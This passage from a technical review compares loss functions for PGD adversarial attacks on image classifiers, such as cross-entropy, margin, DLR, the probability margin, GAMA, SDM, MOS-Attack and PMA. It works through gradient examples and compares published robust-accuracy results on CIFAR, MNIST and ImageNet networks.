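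- true class: −(b − a)/b²
- second class: 1/b
- third class: −a/b²

On the photograph, a is 0.5 and b is 2, which gives weights of −0.375 for Persian cat, 0.5 for Siamese cat and −0.125 for tabby cat. PGD therefore lowers the tabby logit as well as the Persian one, leaving Siamese cat as the only class with a logit close to Persian cat's. Croce and Hein describe this as a bias towards points where the top two logits are nearly equal and the third is further below. As a shrinks, the third class's weight approaches zero and the direction approaches that of the plain margin.

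These effects all come from differentiating DLR's denominator. If the attacker detached it, as MIFPE does with its scaling factor, DLR would be the margin divided by a constant, and PGD would take the same steps as with the margin. So for PGD, the two losses differ because DLR pulls on the third logit, not because it is invariant to scale.

That pull can mislead an attack. Suppose the logits are 4.0 for Persian cat, the true class, and 3.0 for both Siamese and tabby cat. DLR is then −1. If the Persian logit falls to 3.1, the network is close to an error, but DLR is still −0.1/0.1 = −1. When second and third place are tied, the true class has a weight of zero, and the loss rises only if a gap opens between the two rivals. Auto-PGD would therefore record no improvement from the drop in the Persian logit.

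A targeted version needs a different denominator. If the attacker simply replaced the strongest wrong class by a target that is currently third, numerator and denominator would cancel to −1 again. Croce and Hein avoid this by averaging the third and fourth logits:

DLR_t = (z_t − z_y) / (z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2)

The targeted DLR loss is −2.0/2.5 = −0.8 with tabby cat as the target and −3.0/2.5 = −1.2 with truck. Its numerator is the simple difference, so a positive value means that the target scores higher than the true class, but the network may still output another class. This is enough for AutoAttack, which counts any error as a success. DLR requires at least three classes, and its targeted version requires at least four.

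### Margins between probabilities

The attacker can also take the margin after the softmax. Write m for the strongest wrong class. The probability margin is

PM = p_m − p_y

or 0.333 − 0.549 = −0.216 on the photograph. The softmax preserves the order of the classes, so PM has the same sign as M and matches success just as exactly. Unlike M, it depends on every logit, because they all appear in the denominator of the softmax.

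Its gradient turns out to be a mixture of two cross-entropy gradients. For any positive quantity p, the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so ∇p = p·∇log p. Applying this to both terms gives

∇PM = p_m · ∇log p_m − p_y · ∇log p_y

Untargeted cross-entropy is CE = −log p_y, and cross-entropy aimed at m is CE_m = log p_m. Therefore

∇PM = p_y · ∇CE + p_m · ∇CE_m

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, derive this identity and observe that the plain margin is the unweighted sum of the same two losses. The logarithm of the softmax denominator appears in both with opposite signs and cancels:

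CE + CE_m = log p_m − log p_y = z_m − z_y = M

On the photograph, that is 0.600 − 1.100 = −0.500.

M and PM combine the same two losses, M in equal parts and PM in proportion to the probabilities. While the network is right, p_y is larger than p_m, so untargeted cross-entropy has the larger share in PM. A class j other than y and m then has a weight of (p_y − p_m)·p_j, which is small and positive. This weight shrinks to zero as p_m approaches p_y, and when the two are equal, PM and M give PGD the same direction. Once p_m is larger than p_y, the weight is negative and PGD lowers the other classes.

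Xie and colleagues argue from the identity that PM should be more effective than M. The identity can't show this by itself, because M also combines the two losses, and the right proportions have to be found by experiment. The exact proportions don't seem to matter much. Xie and colleagues tried β·p_m − p_y on six networks with β between 0.5 and 1.5, and no network's robust accuracy varied by more than 0.56 percentage points. With plain PGD, a β of 0.75 did at least as well as a β of 1 on all six networks. With PMA, their two-stage attack based on the loss, a β of 1 did slightly better on all six. When β is 0.75, the loss turns positive only once p_m exceeds p_y by a third, so its sign no longer matches success. PGD doesn't need the sign to match, as long as the loss leads it in the right direction and the attacker checks for success separately.

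### The gradients side by side

The table shows each loss's value on the cat photograph and its weight for each class. The last row shows the gradient entry for the pixel from the first section. Increasing that pixel's value raises the Persian logit at a rate of 1.0 and the Siamese logit at 1.2, and lowers the tabby logit at 2.0.

| | CE | CE aimed at Siamese | Margin | DLR | Probability margin |
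|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.600 | −1.100 | −0.500 | −0.250 | −0.216 |
| Persian cat (true) | −0.451 | −0.549 | −1 | −0.375 | −0.430 |
| Siamese cat | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.405 |
| Tabby cat | 0.074 | −0.074 | 0 | −0.125 | 0.016 |
| Truck | 0.027 | −0.027 | 0 | 0 | 0.006 |
| Speed sign | 0.017 | −0.017 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Example pixel | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

PGD darkens the pixel under untargeted cross-entropy and brightens it under the other four losses. Siamese cat has 94% of the positive weight under both the probability margin and MIFPE, compared with 74% under cross-entropy.

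The losses differ most in the tabby row. If brightening a pixel raises the tabby logit and affects no other, PGD brightens it under cross-entropy and the probability margin, darkens it under DLR, and leaves it unchanged under the margin. The probability margin's weight is only 0.016, but PGD keeps just the sign, so the pixel still moves by a full step.

The margin's weights keep their full size until the margin reaches κ, beyond which the loss is flat. But when a different wrong class becomes the highest-scoring one, the whole weight of 1 jumps to it, and if two wrong classes are nearly level, the gradient may switch back and forth between them. Untargeted cross-entropy has no such jumps because it contains no maximum over classes.

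DLR changes more abruptly. Just before second and third place swap, PGD raises one of the two logits and lowers the other with equal weight, and just after the swap it does the reverse. DLR is also flat once the true class has dropped to third place, because the numerator and denominator are then the same gap, so the loss is exactly 1 and its gradient is zero. This doesn't affect a test of robust accuracy, where the image already counts as an error, but it hinders an attacker who wants to push the true class further down.

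The probability margin has the same underflow problem as cross-entropy, so multiplying the photograph's logits by 250 also sets all of the loss's weights to zero. The loss is also nearly flat once the network is almost certain of a wrong class. Its weights jump when the runner-up changes, as the margin's do, although the overtaken class keeps a little weight as long as the network is right.

### How new is the probability margin?

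The probability margin, which Xie and colleagues present as a new loss, appeared earlier in *Superclass Adversarial Attack* (2022). In that paper, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki call the same formula prob-CW and also describe it as their own proposal.

Two years before that, Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, had used the probability margin in an attack called GAMA. GAMA maximises the "maximum margin loss in probability space" plus an extra term that fades out during the attack. They also ran PGD on the probability margin alone, against a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, an adversarial training method. After 100 steps, robust accuracy was 53.94%, compared with 54.19% for the logit margin. The probability margin was also slightly stronger with 10 steps and with five restarts. These results were a first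 sign, on one network, that it beats the logit margin. Xie and colleagues cite neither paper. They add the gradient identity and a much larger set of tests.

In 2016, Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives for targeted attacks. One was a margin between probabilities, the target's minus the largest other, capped at zero. With random targets on MNIST, it succeeded in 44% to 74% of cases, depending on how the attacker kept pixel values within their valid range, while the logit margin succeeded in all of them.

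The later results probably differ because the methods differ. Carlini and Wagner's attack weighs the loss against the size of the change, using one constant c throughout a run. On an ordinary, confident network, the target's probability starts close to zero and hardly responds to small changes. For another objective based on that probability, Carlini and Wagner found an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, roughly a 500,000-fold increase. A constant large enough to start the attack is far too large near the end. PGD has no such constant, and it takes a full step however small the gradient is, unless the gradient underflows. The later tests also used adversarially trained networks, which tend to be less confident.

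Kumano and colleagues propose another variant, weighted-CW, which multiplies each logit by its probability:

p_m·z_m − p_y·z_y

The loss is about −1.03 on the photograph, but its sign doesn't reliably show whether an attack has succeeded. For example, a two-class network that gives the true class a logit of −1 and the other class −2 classifies the input correctly, with probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. The loss is nevertheless positive, at (0.269 × −2) − (0.731 × −1) = 0.193. Adding 10 to both logits makes the loss negative without changing the prediction or the probabilities.

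## Choosing the wrong class and changing the loss during an attack

PGD on the margin always raises the logit of whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit, even though it may be impossible to make that class win within the budget. If no allowed change to the cat photograph can close the half-point gap to Siamese cat, but one could make tabby cat the top class, the attack may still push toward Siamese cat at every step and fail.

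### One attack per wrong class

Gowal and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier that has three classes and takes a single number as input. To put figures on their example, suppose the attacker can shift the input by any δ from −1 to 1, and the gaps z_i − z_y for the two wrong classes are

class 1: −0.5 + 0.4δ

class 2: −0.5 − 0.6δ

No allowed δ makes the network predict class 1, whose gap is still −0.1 at δ = 1. The network does predict class 2 at δ = −1, where that class's gap is 0.1. But class 1 is ahead of class 2 for any positive δ, so PGD on the margin increases δ to 1, where the network is still correct. An attack from a random starting point therefore fails half the time, and at least one of two such attacks succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5², or 75%. In a harder version, class 2 is ahead of class 1 only near the edge of the budget, and two random starts succeed 25% of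 the time. Each start then has about a 13% chance of success, so even 20 starts would all fail about 6% of the time.

Their remedy, MultiTargeted, runs a separate attack for each wrong class t, with the loss z_t − z_y. In the example, the attack on class 2 moves left from every starting point, so two attacks always succeed. The reason this loses nothing is that the order of two maxima doesn't matter:

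max_δ max_{t≠y} (z_t − z_y) = max_{t≠y} max_δ (z_t − z_y)

The left side is a single attack on the margin, and the right side is one attack per class, each with a fixed target. If the network is linear, every gap z_t − z_y is linear too, so PGD can't get stuck at a local peak when maximizing it. The margin is the maximum of several linear functions, so it can have several local peaks, as can cross-entropy. Gowal and colleagues prove that MultiTargeted always finds the best change for a linear network, provided it runs at least once per wrong class and the set of allowed inputs is convex.

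They also drew a million random linear classifiers with three classes and one input. When an error existed, two ordinary attacks found it 96.16% of the time. When only one of the two wrong classes was reachable, the figure fell to 92.39%. This last case matters most because good classifiers should have few reachable wrong classes.

This guarantee does not extend to deep networks, and Gowal and colleagues constructed examples in which the ordinary attack does better. In their tests on real networks, MultiTargeted took first place on the public leaderboards for two CIFAR-10 networks, reducing robust accuracy to 44.03% and 53.07%. On an MNIST network, however, ordinary PGD with carefully tuned settings was slightly stronger, reducing robust accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.36% for MultiTargeted.

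### BETA and the cost of many classes

Robey and colleagues reach nearly the same attack by a different argument, which starts from the fact that the highest margin within the budget is positive whenever an adversarial example exists. Their attack, BETA ("best targeted attack"), keeps one altered image per wrong class, improves each with an off-the-shelf optimiser, and returns the one with the largest margin.

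They also give a small example in which CE fails even at its true maximum. The input (x₁, x₂) is (0, −1), the three logits are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁, and the first class is correct. The attacker can change the input by an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.8.

| | Change to the input | Logits | CE | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest CE | (0, 0.8) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.970 | −0.20 |
| Largest gap for class 3 | (0.57, 0.57) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.920 | 0.13 |

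Maximising CE lowers the true logit as far as possible but leaves the two wrong logits tied just below it, so the network still classifies the input correctly. Targeting class 3 lowers the true logit less but raises the class 3 logit, and the network misclassifies the input. This example is good evidence against CE but not against the ordinary margin, which would also succeed here because the attack can reach either wrong class, whichever one it follows.

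On nine CIFAR-10 networks, BETA with 30 steps per class came within 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's robust accuracy and was about five times faster on average. But Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss, also with 30 steps, was slightly stronger than BETA on eight of the nine and tied on the other. The benefit seems to come from trying every class, whichever targeted loss the attacker uses.

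At 100 steps per target, trying every wrong class takes 900 steps per image on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 99,900 on ImageNet, which has 1,000. To save steps, Gowal and colleagues suggest targeting only the wrong classes with the highest logits. AutoAttack uses nine targets, and Sriramanan and colleagues use five. A shorter list brings back some of the risk of choosing the wrong target, since it may leave out the only class the attack can reach. An attacker who needs a prediction outside a whole group of classes, such as all breeds of cat, can likewise target each class outside the group.

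### An extra term that fades out

GAMA, by Sriramanan and colleagues, adds a term to the probability margin to get the benefit of several targets in a single run:

L = p_m − p_y + λ · Σ_i (p_i − p_i⁰)²

Here p_i⁰ is the initial probability of class i, and λ falls steadily to zero during the attack. The extra term rewards any movement away from the original prediction. Its derivative with respect to p_i is 2λ(p_i − p_i⁰), so a class that has already gained probability is pushed higher.

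Suppose that after a few steps on the cat photograph, the probability of Persian cat has gone from 0.549 to 0.450, Siamese cat from 0.333 to 0.350, and tabby cat from 0.074 to 0.156. Siamese cat is still well ahead of tabby cat, but tabby cat has gained far more. The margin alone would put a weight of 1 on the Siamese probability and 0 on the tabby probability, so the attack would not aim for tabby cat. With λ = 25, the extra term adds 0.85 to the Siamese weight and 4.1 to the tabby weight, which gives tabby cat more than twice the weight of Siamese cat. Once λ reaches zero, the loss is the ordinary probability margin again.

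GAMA also starts from a corner of the allowed region, where every pixel value is shifted up or down by the full ε, and reduces the step size at fixed points during the attack. Sriramanan and colleagues offer a second version that replaces PGD with the Frank-Wolfe method, which moves part of the way towards a corner at each step. This version is stronger when the attack is limited to about ten steps.

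With a single run of 100 steps, GAMA gave robust accuracy 0.3 to 1.0 points below the best of PGD, both versions of Auto-PGD and FAB on all ten CIFAR-10 networks in the comparison. It also came within 0.4 points of a margin attack on the five top-scoring wrong classes, which needs five runs. On the TRADES network from the previous section, robust accuracy was 53.94% with the probability margin alone and 53.29% with GAMA. The extra term may not account for all of that difference, because the starting noise also helped.

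### Cross-entropy first, then a margin

A simpler option is to switch between existing losses. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) divides a PGD run into equal stages and uses a different loss in each. With two stages and 100 steps, for example, the attacker maximises CE for 50 steps, then continues from the resulting point with the margin or DLR loss.

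Every attack in their test had 100 steps of the same size, the same starting point and no restarts, so only the loss differed. On all 25 networks, CE followed by DLR gave a lower robust accuracy than either loss alone. The average improvement over the better of the two was 1.39 points on CIFAR-10, 1.19 on CIFAR-100 and 2.29 on ImageNet.

Switching losses doesn't help by itself. The results of using the margin loss followed by DLR were always within 0.06 points of those from the margin loss alone. Both losses follow the leading wrong class, so the second stage mostly continues the first. CE makes a good first stage, probably because it gives weight to every wrong class. It lowers the true class's logit without committing to one rival, and the leading wrong class may be different by the end of the stage.

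Antoniou and colleagues illustrate the idea with a linear network on which, they say, the margin loss fails and cross-entropy succeeds within an ℓ2 budget of 0.4. With the weights they print, the nearest misclassified point is 0.5 away, so no attack could succeed within that budget. The example works with a slightly larger budget, which is enough to reach the other wrong class but not the leading one.

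### Splitting the margin into its two terms

*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang et al., 2020) describes another way the margin can mislead an attack. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the Persian logit at a rate of 1.0 and the Siamese logit at 0.8. The margin's gradient entry is −0.2, so PGD darkens the pixel, even though this lowers the Siamese logit. If the same happens at most pixels, the attack mainly lowers the true class's logit and rarely raises a rival's. That is the right choice while the network is close to linear, but the Siamese logit might have climbed steeply further from the current image.

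Their margin decomposition attack therefore begins with one of the two terms:

- for the first 20 of 100 steps, maximise max_{i≠y} z_i in even-numbered runs and −z_y in odd-numbered runs;
- for the remaining 80, maximise the full margin.

In each stage the step size starts at twice the budget and shrinks to zero.

On four defended networks with strongly imbalanced gradients, 20 steps of PGD on the largest wrong-class logit alone succeeded more often than 20 steps on the full margin. The step size was the same, so the difference came from the loss. Across 17 CIFAR-10 defences, the full margin decomposition attack lowered robust accuracy by 0.5 to 6.4 points compared with the best of four other untargeted attacks. Most of this advantage disappears when every attack targets each class in turn. Margin decomposition and DLR then differ by less than 0.3 points on 14 of the 17 networks.

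One cause of the imbalance is label smoothing, a training technique that assigns some probability to the wrong classes. When Ma and colleagues added it to standard adversarial training, robust accuracy under PGD rose from 45.32% to 51.15%. Under the stronger margin decomposition attack, accuracy fell slightly, from 44.70% to 44.54%, so label smoothing had made PGD less effective without making the model more robust.

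PMA, the attack by Xie and colleagues, keeps the two stages but replaces logits with probabilities. It maximises either p_m or −p_y for the first 25 of 100 steps, and then p_m − p_y. In the published algorithm, odd-numbered runs, including the first, start with −p_y. The gradient of −p_y is p_y times the gradient of cross-entropy, so PGD takes the same steps with either loss, barring underflow. A single run of PMA is therefore 25 steps of cross-entropy followed by 75 of the probability margin, which closely resembles alternating objectives.

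### Sequential Difference Maximization

Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), the staged attack by Liu and colleagues, begins in the same way. Its first stage also maximises −p_y. The later stages, numbered n = 2, 3 and so on, push down the other classes one at a time with a ratio loss:

L_n = (p_m − p_y) / (h − s · (p_m − p_(n) − h) + ζ)

Here p_(n) is the n-th largest probability, s is the sign of p_m − p_y, h is half the largest value of p_m − p_(n) (presumably over a batch of images), and ζ = 10⁻¹⁰ prevents division by zero. While the network classifies the image correctly, s is −1 and the denominator is p_m − p_(n) + ζ. Once the attack succeeds, the denominator becomes 2h − (p_m − p_(n)) + ζ. In both cases, the loss rises when p_m rises or p_(n) falls.

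On the cat photograph, if the order of the classes stays the same, the five stages work as follows.

1. Lower the Persian probability.
2. The second-largest probability is Siamese cat's own, so p_m − p_(2) is zero and the denominator is just ζ. The loss is the probability margin multiplied by 10¹⁰, and PGD takes the same steps as with the probability margin.
3. The third-largest is tabby cat's, so the loss is −0.216/0.259, or about −0.84. Its derivative is −3.9 for the Persian probability, 7.1 for the Siamese and −3.2 for the tabby. The attack now pushes tabby cat down almost as hard as Persian cat.
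4. Truck takes tabby cat's place in the formula.
5. Speed sign takes truck's place.

Stage 3 resembles DLR, which also lowers the third class, but SDM moves on to a different class after a few steps.

The five stages make up one cycle. Each stage starts from the last point of the one before, and a new cycle starts where the previous one ended. Liu and colleagues divide the steps like this:

| Total steps | Cycles | Stages per cycle | Steps per stage |
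|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 20 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 50 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 200 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| 500 | 4 | 5 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5 | 40 |

They tested SDM on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks from five adversarial training methods, under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets, and gave each attack 1,000 steps. On average, the networks' error rate under SDM was 3.49 percentage points higher than under PGD, 2.80 points higher than under Auto-PGD on CE and 1.57 points higher than under Auto-PGD on DLR. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, the ℓ∞ error rate was 49.15% under PGD, 49.61% under Auto-PGD on CE, 52.86% under Auto-PGD on DLR and 53.30% under SDM.

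For four of the training methods on CIFAR-10, SDM alone also beat AutoAttack in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 0.75 points. This lead is surprisingly large because AutoAttack is an ensemble that already targets nine classes. When Ma and colleagues replaced two of AutoAttack's four attacks with their own, robust accuracy changed by no more than 0.05 points on the 11 networks without imbalanced gradients. SDM's lead needs to be confirmed on other networks.

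### Several losses at once

MOS-Attack, by Guo and colleagues, uses all its losses at every step. It works on a set of K altered copies of the image, usually fewer than the number of losses, and maximises

min_i max_k f_i(δ_k)

where f_i(δ_k) is the value of loss i on copy k. For each loss, the attacker takes the copy that scores highest, and then works on the loss whose best score is lowest. Suppose there are two losses, and one copy scores 0.9 and 0.1 on them while another scores 0.2 and 0.8. The best scores are 0.9 and 0.8, so the objective is 0.8. A single compromise copy that scores 0.5 on both would give only 0.5. The copies can therefore specialise.

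The maximum and minimum both switch abruptly, which can make the attack oscillate. Guo and colleagues replace the maximum with LogSumExp (LSE), the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, and the minimum with its mirror image. The result is

g = −μ · log Σ_i [ Σ_k exp(f_i(δ_k)/μ) ]⁻¹

where a smaller μ brings g closer to the original objective. With a single copy, the gradient of g is a weighted average of the gradients of the losses, and loss i has a weight proportional to exp(−f_i/μ). On the photograph, with μ = 1 and just CE, the margin and DLR, the weights are 0.16, 0.47 and 0.37.

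MOS-Attack doesn't require anyone to set these weights by hand, but they still depend on the scale of the network's logits, because the objective compares the losses' raw values. If the photograph's logits were ten times as large, the margin would be −5 and would get 98% of the weight.

The full version, MOS-8, combines eight losses: CE, the margin, DLR, a boosted form of CE and four that automated searches had found. Guo and colleagues ran it for 50 steps on 17 networks. With five copies, its success rate was 1.9 to 3.8 points higher than Auto-PGD's on CE with five restarts, which takes about as much compute. Eight separate Auto-PGD runs, one per loss, came within 0.2 points of MOS-8 on every network, so the main benefit of combining the losses is reaching about the same success rate with five copies instead of eight runs.

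They then checked which losses rise together. About 60% of the copies that mattered scored well on all eight losses at once, so the losses seldom conflict. Among the rest, the most common pattern was a group of six losses that included CE, the margin and DLR, and the next was a pair of searched losses. Both losses in that pair reward the attack for making the network's top class less dominant, and neither formula contains the true label. While the network still classifies the input correctly, this lowers the true class's score. After the attack succeeds, it pulls the prediction back towards a tie, which would explain why the pair behaves differently from the others.

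From these groups, Guo and colleagues kept three losses, all from the automated searches. With Y for the one-hot label, they are:

| Loss | Formula |
|---|---|
| Searched loss 2 | exp(−max softmax(z + 2 · softmax(5z))) |
| Searched loss 3 | softmax(−softmax(2 · exp(z) · z)) · (softmax(2z) + 2Y) |
| Searched loss 4 | (softmax(softmax(2z) + z − Y) − Y)² |

The first loss is one of the two that don't use a label, and the last is a squared distance from the label, like the one in Jitter. The next table gives percentage success rates for this version and for the same attack with the three standard losses.

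| Network | CE alone, five restarts | CE, margin and DLR, three copies | Three searched losses, three copies | All eight losses, five copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, network A | 31.62 | 31.47 | 33.60 | 33.51 |
| CIFAR-10, network B | 32.07 | 31.83 | 33.93 | 33.92 |
| CIFAR-10, network C | 30.72 | 30.43 | 33.07 | 33.10 |
| ImageNet | 59.12 | 59.24 | 61.08 | 61.14 |

The two middle columns use the same framework and number of copies, so the gap of about two points between them comes from the losses. Going from one copy to three with the searched losses adds much less, raising the success rate by 0.02 to 0.22 points.

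### Loss, schedule or computation?

Combining the three standard losses in MOS-Attack gains almost nothing, but Antoniou and colleagues gained over a point by using the same three one after another. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it suggests that the order in which an attack uses its losses matters. The margin loss can dominate MOS-Attack from the first step, whereas their alternating attack uses only CE for the first third of the run.

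The results of Antoniou and colleagues also make it possible to compare the size of each effect. Averaged over their 15 CIFAR-10 networks, robust accuracy falls by the following amounts:

| Change to the attack | Fall in robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| CE, margin and DLR in turn, instead of the best single loss | 1.09 |
| Then a shrinking step size instead of a fixed one | 0.15 |
| Then five runs instead of one | 0.09 |

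Changing the loss during the attack improved results more than ten times as much as using five times the computation. When the alternating attack used the same step-size schedule as GAMA, it came within 0.2 points of GAMA on 14 of the 15 networks. When it used the schedule from margin decomposition, it came within 0.5 points of margin decomposition on all 15. All of these designs improve on a single loss, and the choice among them makes little difference on most networks.

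The single attacks in SDM's main comparison each use one loss throughout, so SDM's lead over them could come entirely from starting with −p_y and then switching to a margin. Comparing SDM with PMA or the alternating attack at the same number of steps would show whether pushing down the third, fourth and fifth classes also helps.

The step size can matter far more on networks with imbalanced gradients. Ma and colleagues tested a defence called adversarial interpolation with three attacks that target every class. The attack that used the plain gap z_t − z_y, with a fixed step of 0.8/255, left robust accuracy at 66.30% despite five restarts. Margin decomposition and Auto-PGD on DLR left it at 37.54% and 37.53%. These two attacks use different losses, but both start with steps of 16/255, which are 20 times as large. The large early steps are therefore the most likely reason they did better.

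## How the single-label losses compare on the same networks

The adversarial interpolation defence shows how easily a comparison of losses can end up measuring differences in step size instead. A fair test changes only the loss and holds fixed the network, test images, budget, optimiser, step sizes, and number of steps and restarts.

### How much the other settings matter

Xie and colleagues tried replacing the sign step of PGD with Adam, a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each pixel. On one CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy changed as follows:

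| Optimiser | CE | Margin | Probability margin | Alternating losses | PMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign step | 70.65 | 68.62 | 68.47 | 67.88 | 67.72 |
| Adam | 72.26 | 69.65 | 69.52 | 68.83 | 71.90 |

With the sign step, PMA, which uses cross-entropy (CE) first and then the probability margin, is the strongest of the five attacks. With Adam, it is weaker than all but CE, and on the ImageNet network Swin-B it is weaker than CE too. Xie and colleagues' figures show PMA behind the plain probability margin with Adam on all six networks they tested, although they write that it stays ahead. PMA may be weaker with Adam because it relies on the large steps at the start of each of its two stages.

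The number of restarts also affects the results when the total number of steps is fixed. Dividing PMA's 100 steps among five restarts raised robust accuracy by 0.23 to 0.46 points, which is more than the difference between many of the losses below.

Very small differences mean little. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets have 10,000 images each, so 0.01 percentage points is a single image, and a different random start could easily change the result on a few images.

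### Six losses under 100 steps of PGD

Yu and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, on 30 networks. They tested each loss with a 100-step attack. For the five losses other than GAMA, the step size started at twice the budget and fell to zero along a cosine curve, and the attacks used momentum of 0.75 and a fixed random seed. GAMA is a complete attack with its own starting noise and schedule, so the results in its column reflect more than the choice of loss. The reference is AutoAttack, which uses at least 4,900 iterations.

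The table gives robust accuracy on ten of the networks. WRN-70-16 is a wide residual network with 70 layers. MMA is a form of adversarial training meant to increase each image's distance from the decision boundary, and YOPO is a faster version of standard adversarial training.

| Network | CE | Margin | DLR | GAMA | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard adversarial training | 93.06 | 93.19 | 93.63 | 93.39 | 93.08 | 93.07 | 90.85 |
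| MNIST, MMA | 95.09 | 95.33 | 95.59 | 95.74 | 94.91 | 94.80 | 91.40 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 67.96 | 66.70 | 66.78 | 66.08 | 65.96 | 65.95 | 65.87 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 55.21 | 53.94 | 54.11 | 53.38 | 53.27 | 53.27 | 53.08 |
| CIFAR-10, neural level sets | 79.12 | 40.07 | 45.10 | 79.69 | 40.15 | 40.12 | 39.77 |
| CIFAR-10, MMA | 47.69 | 48.66 | 48.69 | 48.07 | 47.24 | 47.05 | 39.76 |
| CIFAR-10, YOPO | 46.05 | 47.02 | 47.55 | 45.30 | 45.08 | 45.08 | 44.83 |
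| CIFAR-100, progressive hardening | 26.18 | 26.69 | 27.26 | 24.97 | 25.24 | 25.16 | 24.57 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 32.16 | 32.24 | 32.80 | 29.72 | 30.06 | 30.08 | 29.22 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16, ℓ2 budget | 81.71 | 80.93 | 80.94 | 87.74 | 80.57 | 80.57 | 80.53 |

The comparison includes 15 CIFAR-10 networks with an ℓ∞ budget. The averages below exclude neural level sets, whose logits are so large that CE underflows. Switching from CE to DLR lowers robust accuracy by an average of 0.8 points, compared with 1.1 for the margin, 2.0 for GAMA and 2.2 for either version of MIFPE. On 14 of the 15 networks, T-MIFPE comes within 0.4 points of AutoAttack.

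CE beats both the margin and DLR on 12 of the 30 networks, including all five trained on MNIST. One possible reason is that CE gives every wrong class some weight, while the margin uses only the leading one, which is evidently often the wrong choice on networks like the MMA one. AutoAttack lowers that network's accuracy 7.3 points further than any of the single losses, and much of that gap probably comes from trying several target classes. Croce and Hein found that on another MMA network, the untargeted DLR loss left 50.26% robust accuracy, while the version with nine targets left 41.74%.

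The results differ on MNIST, where Croce and Hein found that Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was the strongest part of AutoAttack on all nine of their networks. Choosing a better loss for PGD therefore matters less there than adding a different kind of attack.

The margin loss produces stronger attacks than DLR on all 30 networks. On neural level sets the gap is five points, even though DLR was designed to handle badly scaled logits. This is probably because DLR also acts on the third logit.

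### Does T-MIFPE always win?

Yu and colleagues claim "substantial and consistent improvements" over CE, the margin, DLR and GAMA on every network. Their own table has six exceptions:

- CE is stronger on the MNIST network with standard adversarial training, by 0.01 points.
- The margin is stronger on neural level sets, by 0.05 points.
- GAMA is stronger on two of the three CIFAR-100 networks and on both ImageNet networks, by 0.14 to 0.36 points.

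They also say that both versions of MIFPE always beat CE. The MNIST exception contradicts this too, although by only one or two images. It is easy to miss because the table lists improvements of 0.18 and 0.19 points for that network, while subtracting the accuracies gives a slight loss.

T-MIFPE's advantage over the original MIFPE is even smaller. It is stronger on 22 networks, equal on six and slightly weaker on the two ImageNet networks. Its largest gain is 0.19 points, on the CIFAR-10 MMA network, and most gains are below 0.05. This is consistent with the calculation in the section on cross-entropy, where MIFPE's fixed scale was close to the optimum.

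On neural level sets, GAMA leaves accuracy at 79.69% because it is built on the probability margin, which underflows just as CE does. On all five networks with an ℓ2 budget, GAMA is 4.6 to 8.1 points weaker than CE, while the other losses are within 1.2 points of CE. This ℓ2 gap probably comes from the settings. GAMA's usual starting noise shifts every pixel by the full ℓ∞ budget, which makes no sense for an ℓ2 budget, and Yu and colleagues don't say how they adapted it.

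AutoAttack's reference accuracy of 18.95% on the second ImageNet network also looks wrong. It is 6.6 points below the accuracy under the best single attack and identical to the figure for a CIFAR-100 network in the same table.

### The probability margin on 29 leading networks

Xie and colleagues tested newer and stronger networks, taking the top 10 from the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, the top 8 for CIFAR-100 and the top 11 for ImageNet. Under 100 steps of PGD, the probability margin gave a lower robust accuracy than CE, the margin and DLR on all 29 networks. On average, it beat the best of those three by 0.25 points on CIFAR-10, about 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and 1.3 on ImageNet.

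The lead grows with the number of classes, which makes sense for a loss that depends on every logit. But the ImageNet networks also have different architectures, many of them transformers or modern convolutional designs, so the number of classes may not fully explain the trend.

The probability margin is the best of the four losses in this comparison, which doesn't include MIFPE. MIFPE appears only in a second comparison, of complete attacks, where plain PGD on MIFPE beats plain PGD on the probability margin on 28 of the 29 networks, by 0.30 to 0.77 points.

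When PGD alternates between losses during the run, following Antoniou and colleagues, it comes within 0.2 points of MIFPE on the same 28 networks. Both methods move the weight towards the leading wrong class as the attack goes on.

The margin is stronger than DLR under PGD on 28 of the 29 networks. The exception may be a misprint, since Auto-PGD with the same loss on the same network gives a figure a full point lower. CE is weaker than DLR on every CIFAR network but stronger on eight of the 11 ImageNet networks.

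PMA gave the lowest robust accuracy of any individual attack on all 29 networks, though it led the next best by only 0.01 to 0.19 points. It came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on every network and was slightly stronger on two. In one test on Swin-B, it took 718 seconds, about 3% of the 22,328 seconds AutoAttack took.

Xie and colleagues combine PMA with Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss and call the ensemble PMA+. It was stronger than AutoAttack on all 29 networks, by 0.02 to 0.15 points, and took about a quarter of the time. Adding Auto-PGD helps because it succeeds on some images where PMA fails, but it requires 900 more steps because it targets nine classes.

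### A million images

That speed makes much larger tests practical. Xie and colleagues built CC1M, a set of a million images, from a collection of captioned web pictures. They removed broken images and icons, then kept the most typical of the rest, using a statistical measure of how each image relates to its neighbours.

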